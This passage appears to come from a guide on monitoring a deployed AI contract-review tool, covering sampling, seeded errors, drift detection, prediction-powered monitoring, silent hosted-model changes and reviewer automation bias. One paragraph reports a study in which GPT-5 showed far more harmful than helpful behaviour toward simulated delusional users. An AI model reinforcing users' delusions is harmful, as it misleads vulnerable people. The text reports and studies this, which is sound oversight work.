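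The study is weaker evidence that slope alarms are useful in practice. Xu predicted in advance that a restarted score would raise a slope alarm for the frozen model in the held-out years, but it didn't. Xu chose the main slope test only after seeing the results. In simulations where the slope fell well below the tolerance, the restarted score took a median of 45 months to detect the drop. A competing method took 16 months, but it raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the level had changed. Restarting also led to false alarms, as it usually does. With an alarm level of 20 and a slope exactly at the tolerance, the restarted score raised a false alarm in about half of the simulated twelve-year runs.

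Xu's delays apply to books of thousands of loans whose outcomes are all known. The audit firm finds about 40 relevant contracts a month and has to pay auditors to read 1,000 to find them. It can expect to catch a jump to 15% within a few months, but it would need to read many more contracts to notice a rise from 4% to 6%.

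## Monitoring when correct answers come late or never

Reading 1,000 contracts a month to find 40 relevant ones is expensive, so a firm may prefer to judge its tool by the contracts that auditors open anyway, which are the ones the tool flagged. This *selective checking* can make a worsening tool look better, because auditors see its false alarms but not the relevant contracts it missed. Suppose the tool flags 450 contracts a month and 388 of them contain a relevant clause, so 86% of its flags are right. After an update it flags 360, of which 340 are right, or 94%. The auditors waste less time on false alarms, but the tool now misses 15% of relevant contracts, up from 3%.

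Hospitals have had this problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. An outside study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Nobody had recognised this in routine use, because doctors see alerts one patient at a time. (The model may have been that bad from the start.)

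Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, foresee the same problem if hospitals let AI report normal X-rays alone, which UK law does not yet allow. Radiologists would no longer see those images, so the usual audits of discrepancies would stop. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI has called normal. Waiting for staff to report harm is unlikely to be enough, because staff report few of their problems with medical devices.

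### Looking for misses among cleared contracts

If the tool misses 3% of relevant contracts, 12 of the roughly 9,600 contracts it has cleared are relevant. Auditors who read a random sample of 500 cleared contracts will find 0.6 misses on average, and about half the time they will find none. If the miss rate is 15%, the cleared contracts include 60 misses, and a sample of the same size will contain about 3 on average and none only 4% of the time.

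A sample of 500 cleared contracts with no misses is therefore good evidence that nothing has gone badly wrong, but it cannot show that the tool is within its tolerance. It shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is at most about 12%. To lower that limit to 5%, the auditors would have to read about 1,300 cleared contracts without finding a miss.

The auditors can improve their chance of finding misses by reading more of the contracts where they expect them. Suppose 1,200 of the cleared contracts are scans or have annexes or amendments, and these contain 9 of the 12 misses. If the auditors read 200 of these contracts and 300 of the others, they find 1.6 misses on average instead of 0.6. To estimate the total, they weight each miss by the inverse of its contract's chance of selection, so a miss in the risky group counts as 6 and a miss elsewhere as 28. The standard error of the estimated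 total falls from about 15 contracts to about 11.

Auditors can overdo this. With 400 risky contracts and 100 others, they would find about 3 misses, but the standard error would rise to 16, because a single miss among the others would now count as 84. That split would give a firm examples to learn from but a poor estimate of its miss rate.

The third remedy is to seed errors. If a tester plants 100 clauses, the tool should miss about 3 if its miss rate is 3% and about 15 if it is 15%, so the tester can estimate the miss rate without reading thousands of contracts.

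| Remedy | Misses found at a 3% rate | Misses found at a 15% rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cleared contracts at random | 0.6 | 3 | Very few misses to count |
| 200 risky contracts and 300 others | 1.6 | 8 | Depends on knowing where the risk is |
| 100 planted clauses | 3 | 15 | Real clauses may be harder to find |

The 8 in the second row is based on the assumption that the new misses fall in the risky group as often as the old ones did. If they all fell among ordinary contracts, the auditors would find about 3, roughly as many as with a random sample. A sensible firm would plant clauses often to catch sudden failures. It would also read a mildly weighted sample of real contracts, because only those can reveal kinds of misses that nobody thought to test with planted clauses.

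### Watching the inputs for drift

In some fields, organisations cannot buy the right answer because it does not exist yet. A lender, for example, may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Many organisations therefore monitor what they can see immediately. A *drift detector* compares recent inputs with those from a reference period and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set amount.

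A common measure in finance is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts the inputs into groups and calculates

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ),

where *a*ᵢ is the share of recent inputs in group *i* and *b*ᵢ is the share in the reference period. The index is 0 if nothing has changed, and analysts usually treat anything over 0.2 as significant. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that such thresholds have no theoretical grounding.

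If scans rise from 5% to 25% of the contracts the tool reads, the index is 0.37, and the alarm is justified because the tool reads scans badly. If a new typeface goes from 10% to 50% of contracts, the index is 0.88, even if the tool reads the new typeface as well as the old one. If the supplier installs a worse model and the contracts stay the same, the index is 0.

The threshold is also unrelated to the firm's 5% tolerance. The tool exceeds that tolerance once scans make up more than a sixth of the relevant contracts, but the index is only 0.16 if scans also make up a sixth of all contracts.

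Statisticians write P(*X*) for the mix of inputs and P(*Y*|*X*) for the way correct answers depend on them. An input detector tracks only P(*X*). If a new accounting rule makes a familiar clause affect revenue, P(*Y*|*X*) changes but the contracts look the same.

The firm can also watch how many contracts the tool flags each month. A rise in the miss rate from 3% to 15% removes 48 correct flags a month, which someone might notice. A rise to 6% removes only 12, and normal variation could hide that, since the number of relevant contracts could easily vary by 20 from month to month. Even a large drop is ambiguous, because the clients may have signed fewer contracts of that kind.

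### Separating harmful changes from harmless ones

Several methods try to estimate errors, rather than change, without new labels. The simplest uses the system's own confidence. Suppose the tool clears 9,600 contracts, giving 9,000 of them a 0.05% chance of containing a relevant clause and the other 600 a 1.25% chance. Adding up these probabilities gives 4.5 + 7.5 = 12 expected misses. The sum is right as long as the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 1.25% of the contracts given a 1.25% chance do contain a clause, for example. But if an update makes the tool overlook clauses without changing the probabilities it reports, the sum stays at 12 when the true number is 60.

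A second approach is to train another model to predict where the first one errs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) credits Amoukou and colleagues with a monitor of this kind designed to ignore harmless changes. Such a monitor works only while new errors resemble the ones the second model learned from.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for models that make predictions from tables of data. The test briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on some familiar, labelled cases while contradicting its earlier predictions on new, unlabelled ones. If the new cases resemble the familiar ones, these goals conflict, and the model does worse on the labelled cases. An unusually good result on the labelled cases is a warning sign, because the model can meet both goals when the new cases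 are very different.

Across 14 datasets, the test detected harmful changes at least as well as 15 other methods and was better at not raising alarms over harmless ones. The theory behind it is weaker than the results. The proof that the signal appears covers only extreme changes, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers estimated it. The researchers also used data they knew had shifted to help choose one setting for their main results, so their limit on false alarms does not cover those results. And an audit firm that buys its model from a supplier usually cannot retrain any part of it.

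Such a firm could more easily borrow an idea from *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026). They reproduce an observed change on old cases with known answers and measure how it affects the model. This requires knowing where the change came from. If more contracts seem to lack annexes, clients may be writing shorter contracts, or the intake software may be dropping files. In experiments with simulated faults, separating population changes from data faults generally improved the estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help.

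To try this, the firm would take labelled contracts from its last test round, remove the annexes from some of them, and run the tool again. The result applies to live work only if this change matches the one in the live contracts and the old answers are still correct.

### Correcting a model's guesses with a few labels

*Prediction-powered* risk monitoring combines cheap guesses about many cases with correct answers for a few. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, proposed it in February 2026. It works as follows:

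1. A second model guesses the correct answer for many unlabelled cases. Comparing the system's answers with these guesses gives an apparent error rate, *g*.
2. People label a few cases drawn at random from the same period, which gives a true error rate, *e*.
3. The second model also guesses the answers for those labelled cases, which gives another apparent error rate, *h*.
4. The estimated error rate is η*g* + (*e* − η*h*), where η (eta) sets how much weight the guesses get. The two guess terms cancel on average, so bad guesses do not bias the estimate.
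5. The monitor averages these estimates since the start, calculates an anytime-valid lower limit, and raises the alarm by the same rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure.

Suppose a second model rereads the 9,600 cleared contracts and marks 20 as misses, the auditors read a random 500, and η is one half. The marks alone give an estimate of 10 misses. If the auditors' sample contains no marked contracts and no misses, the estimate stays at 10, whereas the sample alone would give zero. If the sample contains one marked contract and no unmarked misses, the estimate rises to about 20 if the marked contract is a real miss and falls to nearly zero if it is a false alarm.

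The gain depends on how accurate the guesses are. If 10 of the 20 marks are right and there are 12 misses in total, the standard error falls from about 15 contracts to between 11 and 12, the same reduction as reading about 300 more contracts would give. When errors are this rare, the auditors can do better by reading all 20 marked contracts and a random 480 of the others. The standard error is then about 6, because only the two unmarked misses add sampling error.

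The monitor chooses η from past data only, because a choice based on the current cases could bias the estimate. The best value is

η = Cov(*u*, *v*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*v*)],

where *u* is the true error on a case, *v* is the apparent error, *n* is the number of labelled cases and *N* is the number of unlabelled ones. If the guesses have nothing to do with the truth, the covariance is zero and the monitor ignores them. In the experiments, a monitor with an inaccurate second model and an adjustable η did about as well as one that used labels alone, while one with a fixed η could do worse.

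At each step of the main experiments, the monitor received one labelled case and fifteen unlabelled ones. In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images, and the classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, while a monitor using only the labelled cases raised it at about step 800, so the guesses about unlabelled cases saved roughly 40 labels. A monitor with no labels never raised the alarm.

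In the second, they gave a small language model harder questions, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The earlier alarm came at about step 500 and the later one at about step 530, so the earlier alarm saved roughly 30 labels. When GPT-4.1 supplied the guesses, the alarm came at about step 450, which saved around 80 labels. The main settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a firm that allows only 5% should expect longer delays.

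Savings of 5% to 15% are modest, but the method has a stronger guarantee than any monitor without labels. It requires labelled cases drawn at random from current work. If the correct answers arrive three months late, the correction describes how the system performed three months ago. When labels arrive only at intervals, Zhang and colleagues fill the gaps with a bound that uses no labels but requires an extra assumption about how well the system's own scores track its errors.

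### Deciding when the evidence is too thin

Oleg Solozobov, the author of *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its known outcome the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. Solozobov asks whether the evidence in hand can still support a decision about the system, and scores it from 0 to 1 on four dimensions:

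- *Completeness* (*C*) is the share of recent decisions with a confirmed outcome.
- *Freshness* (*F*) falls with the age of the latest outcomes. In the fraud test it is e^(−0.02*t*) after *t* days, so it is 0.55 after a month.
- *Reliability* (*R*) is how well the model performs.
- *Representativeness* (*P*) is how closely current inputs match the reference period.

For fraud detection, the combined score is

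*S* = *A* × (0.2*C* + 0.3*F* + 0.3*R* + 0.2*P*).

The multiplier *A* is 1 unless completeness or reliability drops below a set minimum, in which case it shrinks proportionally. This stops good scores elsewhere from hiding a serious gap. A total below 0.5 means the evidence is insufficient.

The firm can calculate completeness and freshness from its records, but during the blind period it has to estimate the other two from proxies. Solozobov lists seven proxies: shifts in the model's scores, shifts in the inputs, the model's uncertainty, disagreement between models, operational signs such as complaints and overrides, outcomes that arrive early, and approximate labels from other sources. The experiment used only the first three.

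Solozobov's data covered 590,540 online payments over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then altered the data in the five later periods. The proxies reacted in all five periods when the inputs changed, whether or not the labels changed too, but in none when only the labels changed. By the last period, Solozobov had relabelled so many frauds as legitimate that only 0.2% of payments still counted as fraud. The proxy-based score was 0.294, the same as without the relabelling, while the score calculated from the actual labels was 0.008.

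That failure was inevitable, because the three proxies use no labels and Solozobov had changed only the labels. Their perfect detection rate for changed inputs is less impressive than it looks, because the change they detected did no harm. The model's measured performance was 0.179 in the first altered period, compared with 0.178 on the untouched data.

Even without any drift, the score calculated from the actual labels fell from 0.52 after one month to 0.41 after two, mostly because the evidence was ageing. This implies a two-month limit, but that limit depends on a weak model and on the weights and decay rate that Solozobov chose for fraud. An audit firm could reuse the four questions, but it would have to set its own weights and decay rate.

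### Decline behind stable accuracy

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to rank more than five million patients by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days, and treats the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) looked back at 27.8 million yearly records. Of the patients flagged on their 2016 data, 18.3% went into hospital or died, compared with 14.3% of those flagged on their 2020 data. The decline corresponds to 18,288 additional false positives. Overall accuracy and AUC, a measure of ranking, barely changed, so anyone monitoring only those two figures would have missed the decline.

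But most of the decline may have come from a drop in hospital stays and deaths, which fell from 3.76% of patients to 2.97%, partly because the pandemic disrupted care. The algorithm always flags a tenth of patients, so this drop alone would have cut the share of flagged patients who went into hospital or died from 18.3% to about 14.4%, even if the algorithm ranked patients just as well. At both the start and the end of the period, it flagged about 48% of the patients who went into hospital or died. Fewer hospital stays and deaths would also explain why the decline remained when the researchers retrained the algorithm without the inputs that had shifted.

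Whether this counts as deterioration therefore depends on the claim. The health service used the list to measure how many high-risk patients received palliative care, and the list became a worse guide to which patients were at high risk. Among flagged patients who received such care, the share of false positives rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020. If the claim had been about missed cases, as it is for the contract tool, the algorithm would have done about as well as before.

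Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found a more worrying pattern in four hospital systems that nobody had modified. One of them, which predicts sepsis, had an AUC of 0.80 before use, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69. A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme. In the first six months the system still ranked patients reasonably well, but its percentages were already misleading, and doctors act when a percentage crosses a threshold. Confidence-based monitors also assume good calibration, so such a monitor could have failed just when the hospital needed it.

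Missing inputs and late data gave earlier warning than outcomes, which took up to eight weeks to arrive in one of the systems. They were also much more closely associated with the loss of calibration than changes in patients' demographics were. The study covers four systems in one organisation and shows only associations, but these signals are easy to collect. An audit firm could count pages with no readable text and annexes that are mentioned in a contract but missing from the file. A jump in either count would be a good reason to label more contracts that week.

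Late outcomes can mislead too. Kopanitsa notes that a warning may lead to early treatment that prevents the predicted illness. The useful warning then looks like a false alarm.

### What monitoring without labels cannot show

Suppose the contract tool receives identical files in two different months and gives identical answers with identical confidence. In the first month, 12 of the cleared contracts are relevant. In the second, a new accounting rule has made another 48 relevant. Any statistic the firm calculates from the files and the tool's answers will be the same in both months, so no monitor that uses only those can tell the months apart, however much data it has. Every method therefore needs an assumption, or some correct answers, to rule out the second month.

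| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Random sample of cleared contracts | The auditors recognise a relevant clause when they read one |
| Seeded errors | The tool finds planted clauses about as easily as real ones |
| Drift detector | Harmful changes alter the inputs it measures, and harmless ones mostly do not |
| Confidence-based estimate | The tool's probabilities stay calibrated |
| Trained error predictor | New errors resemble old ones |
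| Reproducing the change on old cases | The firm copies the right change, and the old answers still hold |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | People label a random draw from current work correctly |
| Early or late outcomes | Early outcomes resemble later ones, and acting on the system's output has not altered them |

A firm can check some of these assumptions, but only with labelled cases, for example by comparing planted clauses with real ones or testing whether the tool's probabilities are still calibrated. It should therefore use unlabelled signals to decide when to read more contracts, and never as a reason to stop reading them. If the accounting rule changes the day after a quarterly sample, the auditors will not find the 48 extra misses for at least three months, even if every automatic monitor runs daily.

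## Deciding which evidence survives a change to the system

The audit firm can't have its auditors read 15,000 contracts for a full test after every update, so it needs a rule for deciding which old results still count. Auditors already have such a rule for ordinary software.

### Benchmarking of automated controls

Companies use programs to prevent accounting errors, such as one that blocks payment of an invoice that doesn't match an order. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard on auditing a company's internal control over financial reporting, allows auditors to carry a test of such a program forward, a strategy known as *benchmarking*. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline. In later years the auditor may conclude that it still works without repeating the test, on two conditions:

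- The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and the auditor keeps testing them.
- The auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline.

The reasoning is that an entirely automated control isn't subject to human lapses, so if it blocked mismatched invoices last year and nobody has altered it, it should block them this year.

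The standard also cautions that a control may depend on tables and parameters as well as code, as an interest calculation depends on a table of rates. Benchmarking works best when the auditor can match the control to a defined program, the program rarely changes, and a reliable report shows when each program was compiled. It can be especially effective for purchased software if the vendor doesn't let anyone modify the source code. Even then, the auditor has to set a new baseline eventually, and sooner if errors would have serious consequences or the business has changed. For example, a control that assumes every amount in a file is positive will stop working if the company starts posting credits, which are negative.

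The standard covers clients' software rather than auditors' own tools, but its reasoning also applies to some parts of the contract tool. If the tool includes a keyword search to guard against misses, the firm can test the search once and then check each year that its code and word list have not changed.

The language model is harder to benchmark, partly because it may answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. This inconsistency alone doesn't rule out benchmarking, because the firm's claim is about a rate. If the tool has a 3% chance of missing each clause and nothing changes, it will miss about 3% of clauses next year too, though not the same ones.

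Input drift is a bigger problem, as it is for the control that assumes positive amounts, so a firm that benchmarks its tool still has to monitor the inputs.

The most serious difficulty is that the firm usually cannot verify that the model is unchanged. A company that buys traditional software has its own copy, which stays the same until someone installs a new one. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can replace it overnight. The supplier's exclusive control of the code, which was reassuring before, now creates this risk, and the firm has no compilation dates to check.

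### Changes behind a fixed model name

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often hosted models change. They monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is an address where a provider offers a particular model) every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token of output, which is a word or part of a word. They also asked for the log-probabilities, the logarithms of the chances that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages:

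*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in two successive sets of 24 requests, and *n* is the number of tokens. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

One study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes come at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of changing at least once between two quarterly tests. The rate varied widely by provider, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none observed on OpenAI's 19 endpoints (which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 a year). Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. A firm can avoid such changes by running a downloaded model on its own computers, but not if it pays someone else to host it.

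Nobody confirmed what these changes were. Two providers said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish changes to the model from changes to hardware or software, so some may have been hardware or software changes.

In a later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI. On 29 January, the company had redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers could have learned this from the changelog, but software that kept requesting the old name would have received the new model.

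A model's stability can depend on which company hosts it, even when its name stays the same. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, monitored the model Kimi K2 at several companies in November 2025. It was completely stable when hosted by its creator, Moonshot, but at DeepInfra nearly every check indicated a change. In December their monitor flagged a change at a third company, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

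These studies show that outputs changed, but not that they got worse. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is more worrying because it measured behaviour that matters to users. It compared how GPT-5 responded to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in August and October 2025. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, another model graded the answers, and the August data came from an earlier benchmark. But GPT-4o, tested the same way, scored about the same both times, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal. Customers had some warning that this could happen, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that the provider can point the model name used in these tests to updated versions.

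### Fixing the version and getting notice

The audit firm should therefore ask for a specific dated version of the model rather than a name that always points to the latest one. It should also keep everything else it controls constant, including the prompt, the settings and the software that prepares the files, and record all of it with each test result. This gives the firm more control over when changes happen, but it can't put them off forever, because suppliers eventually withdraw old models.

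Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a vendor may substitute a new model after a customer has approved the product, and that existing agreements may not require adequate notice. It advises customers to keep every change notice with the decision it led to. For the contract tool, a useful clause in the supplier agreement would require three months' notice and access to the old version during that time. It should cover new models, changes of host or hardware, and any compression of the model to save money.

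A supplier can notify customers only of changes it knows about. Chauvin and colleagues recount that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Customers therefore need their own way to detect such faults.

### Running probe cases every day

The cheapest method is to send the same few inputs every day and check whether the answers change. The hourly test with the letter "x" would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a 100-question mathematics test. However, the "x" test needs log-probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them.

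The 2026 method needs only the text of the answers. The researchers looked for prompts on which two first words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model makes one more likely than the other. They found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints, then sent five prompts three times each and compared the answers with earlier ones. Leshin and colleagues send 800 short requests every few hours and add up the evidence over time with the same kind of running score as the anytime-valid monitors. In trials, their monitor detected a new model, new serving software and compression at the next check. A slight change to the setting that controls randomness took 18 checks to detect.

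An audit firm that buys a finished tool may be unable to send its own prompts to the model inside, but it can send the tool contracts. Suppose it runs the same 30 contracts every day and raises an alarm when five or more answers differ from the baseline. If each answer has a 2.8% chance of differing when nothing has changed, there will be a false alarm about once every two years. At 7.0%, there will be about 20 a year. The firm should therefore run the contracts many times to estimate this rate before choosing the alarm level. An update that permanently changed eight of the answers would almost certainly set off the alarm on the first day.

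Thirty contracts are far too few to show that the miss rate is below 5%. The firm can use them only to detect that something has changed, and it then needs to find out what.

### Running the old and new versions side by side

A better model can still fail where the old one succeeded. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call this a negative flip. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, an old model chose the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu studied five updates within families of small open-weight models. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on two sets of programming problems, every new version failed more than 5% of the problems its predecessor had solved.

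No single signal reliably predicted which answers would flip. Computing the signals also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which suppliers of closed models don't offer. But a firm that can run both versions on the same contracts can look at the cases where the versions disagree instead of trying to predict them.

Suppose both versions of the contract tool process a month's 10,000 contracts and disagree about 60. Auditors read those 60 and find 10 relevant ones, of which the new version caught 7 and the old version caught the other 3. The new version therefore missed four fewer relevant contracts that month, regardless of how many both versions missed. This is weak evidence that the new version is better, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

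The comparison can also save part of the old test. Every clause that the new version misses is either one that the old version also missed or one that the old version caught. So

*p*(new) ≤ *p*(old) + *f*,

where *p* is the miss rate and *f* is the share of relevant contracts that the old version catches and the new one misses. If the old version missed 12 of 601 relevant contracts in its approval test, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3.5%. One month with 3 new misses in 400 is too little data, because adding the upper limit on *f* takes the total above 5%. But after three months with 9 new misses in 1,200, the upper limit on *f* is about 1.4%, and the total is 4.9%. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the firm has 95% confidence that the new version is within its tolerance.

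The auditors would have read about 180 contracts instead of 15,000. This works only if the old version remains available for three months and the contracts still resemble those in the original test. It also fails if the new version makes very different mistakes from the old one. If *f* were above 5%, as the equivalent figure was in Sheng and Lu's programming tests, the firm would need a full new test even if the new version was better overall.

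During the three months, auditors can read every contract that either version flags. If the old version missed a total of 12 relevant contracts in the first month of the example, the only ones left unread would be the 5 that the new version also missed.

### Tracking what each piece of evidence depends on

An update to the model doesn't affect everything the firm has tested. Srivastava proposes an *Evidence Validity Register*, in which each piece of evidence has a list of the components it depends on. The dependence may be critical, relevant or peripheral. The firm classes each change to a component as a patch, a minor change or a major change, and then looks up one of four results:

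- *No effect*: the firm just records the change.
- *Review*: a person confirms that the evidence still holds.
- *Retest*: the firm must rerun the test before using the evidence for new decisions. The old result can support the existing approval until a set deadline.
- *Invalid*: the evidence no longer supports the claim.

The table below applies Srivastava's default rules to a change of model in the contract tool. The examples are invented.

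| Dependence on the model | Evidence | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Miss rate on 601 real contracts | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | Accuracy of the second model that grades the tool's answers | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | Share of the tool's misses that junior staff catch | No effect | No effect | Review |
| None | Check that every contract received reaches the tool | No effect | No effect | No effect |

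Suppose the supplier moves to a new generation of model, which the firm classes as a major change. The 601 contracts no longer support the claim that the tool misses at most 5%, so the claim becomes unresolved. Whoever approved the tool must decide whether staff may keep using it. The firm has to check the grader again, because it may misjudge answers that the new model words differently. It should also consider whether the new output looks different enough to affect the junior staff. The check on incoming files remains valid. If the firm had replaced its intake software instead, that check would probably have been the first to become invalid.

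An invalid result can still be useful. The 601 contracts remain good evidence about the old version, so the side-by-side comparison can build on them, but they can't support the new version without that comparison.

The register depends on a complete list of components, which people who set up AI tools often don't have. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an agent that staff in the legal department of a large aerospace company had built for themselves. When someone asked how anybody would find out if it stopped working correctly, no one knew. An agent like that can get worse without anyone editing it, because a model changes, an index of documents goes out of date or a permission expires. Under Srivastava's rules, if a piece of evidence has no listed dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires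 a retest.

The size of a change is also hard to judge. A supplier may call an update minor because little of the code changed, even though the tool now misses twice as many clauses. When a probe detects a change that nobody can explain, the firm should treat it as major until it learns otherwise.

Srivastava presents the register as an untested proposal and the entries in the table as illustrative defaults. Srivastava also acknowledges that the register doesn't account for small changes that add up. If seven patches each raise the miss rate by 0.3 percentage points, the rate goes from 3% to 5.1%. Under the default rules, each patch would lead only to a review, and a reviewer who compared each version with the one before would see almost no difference. Srivastava recommends setting a limit on cumulative change. The firm should also compare each new version with the last one it fully tested,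 so that it can see the total loss.

### Testing again after a change or approving changes in advance

The FRC leaves more to judgement. It says that an audit firm may choose to certify a tool again for reasons that include:

- updates to components or inputs that materially alter the tool's performance
- a materially different use
- performance problems that someone has observed
- relevant changes to auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's own policies
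- the passage of time

The list covers most of the ways a passed test can stop being reliable evidence, but the first reason is partly circular, because the firm often can't know whether an update has materially altered performance until it has retested the tool. Probe cases and side-by-side runs give it an early indication. The FRC also recommends a process for tracking third parties' updates and controlling whether and how those updates reach the firm's tools. It notes that when a firm releases a tool to a few teams before full certification, those teams often carry out the alternative audit procedures in full at the same time.

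The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices settle in advance how some changes will be evaluated. In a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI-enabled device when first applying to sell it. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), the plan should include the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Once the FDA has cleared or approved the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Some modifications still require a new application.

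Planning ahead has the same advantage as setting the tolerance before a test. However, RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most manufacturers were not using such plans, citing a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues on devices from 2023 to 2025.

Unlike a manufacturer that controls its own software, the audit firm can't list changes that its supplier hasn't told it about, but it can still write a plan for the kinds of change it expects. The plan might cover new versions of the same supplier's model and small edits to the prompt, but not a new use such as finding leases, or a change in how the tool divides long contracts. For each covered change, the firm would run the old and new versions for three months, have auditors read every disagreement, and switch only if the upper limit on the new version's miss rate was at most 5%. It would also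 rerun the tests for scans, split clauses and amendments. If the supplier won't keep the old version available for three months, the firm can't follow this plan, and after each major update its auditors will have to read the contracts themselves until the new version has passed a full test.

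## Testing the people who check the output

A tool that misses more than 5% of the relevant contracts may still be usable if people check its work. When the contract tool misses 30 of the 400, the firm stays within its tolerance if the junior staff who spot-check cleared contracts find 14 of the 30, but not if they find only 5. The same people open the same number of files either way, so the check looks the same from outside.

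Srivastava does not count human involvement by itself as a safeguard. Review counts only after someone has measured how well reviewers catch seeded errors at a realistic workload, and only if the reviewer can block or reverse the action.

### Multiplying the right miss rates

The share of relevant contracts that get past both the tool and the juniors is

P(tool misses) × P(juniors miss, given that the tool missed).

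If the tool misses 7.5% of contracts and juniors find 14 of the 30 in their test, they miss 53%, so 7.5% × 53% = 4% of contracts get past both. The 53% has to be measured on contracts that the tool missed, because people and software often fail on the same ones.

Suppose 100 of the 400 relevant contracts are hard to read and 300 are easy. The tool misses 27 hard ones and 3 easy ones, or 7.5% overall. In a separate test, the juniors read all 400 without the tool and miss 60 hard ones and 20 easy ones, or 20% overall. If the juniors check everything the tool clears, about 16 contracts (4.1%) get through, because nearly all of the tool's misses are hard contracts and the juniors miss 60% of those. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give only 1.5%, or 6 contracts.

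We can infer very little about how often both safeguards fail from their average failure rates alone. According to Srivastava, if two safeguards fail at rates *p* and *q*, they both fail at a rate between max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and the smaller of *p* and *q*. For 7.5% and 20%, the range is zero to 7.5%, and at the upper end the juniors catch nothing that the tool missed.

Seeing the system's answer also makes people do worse on the questions it gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of help from the model raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions it had answered correctly. On the 76 it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance. When people were shown the model's wrong answers directly, they adopted them more than half the time.

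### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. Juniors who review contracts the system has cleared are mainly at risk of errors of omission.

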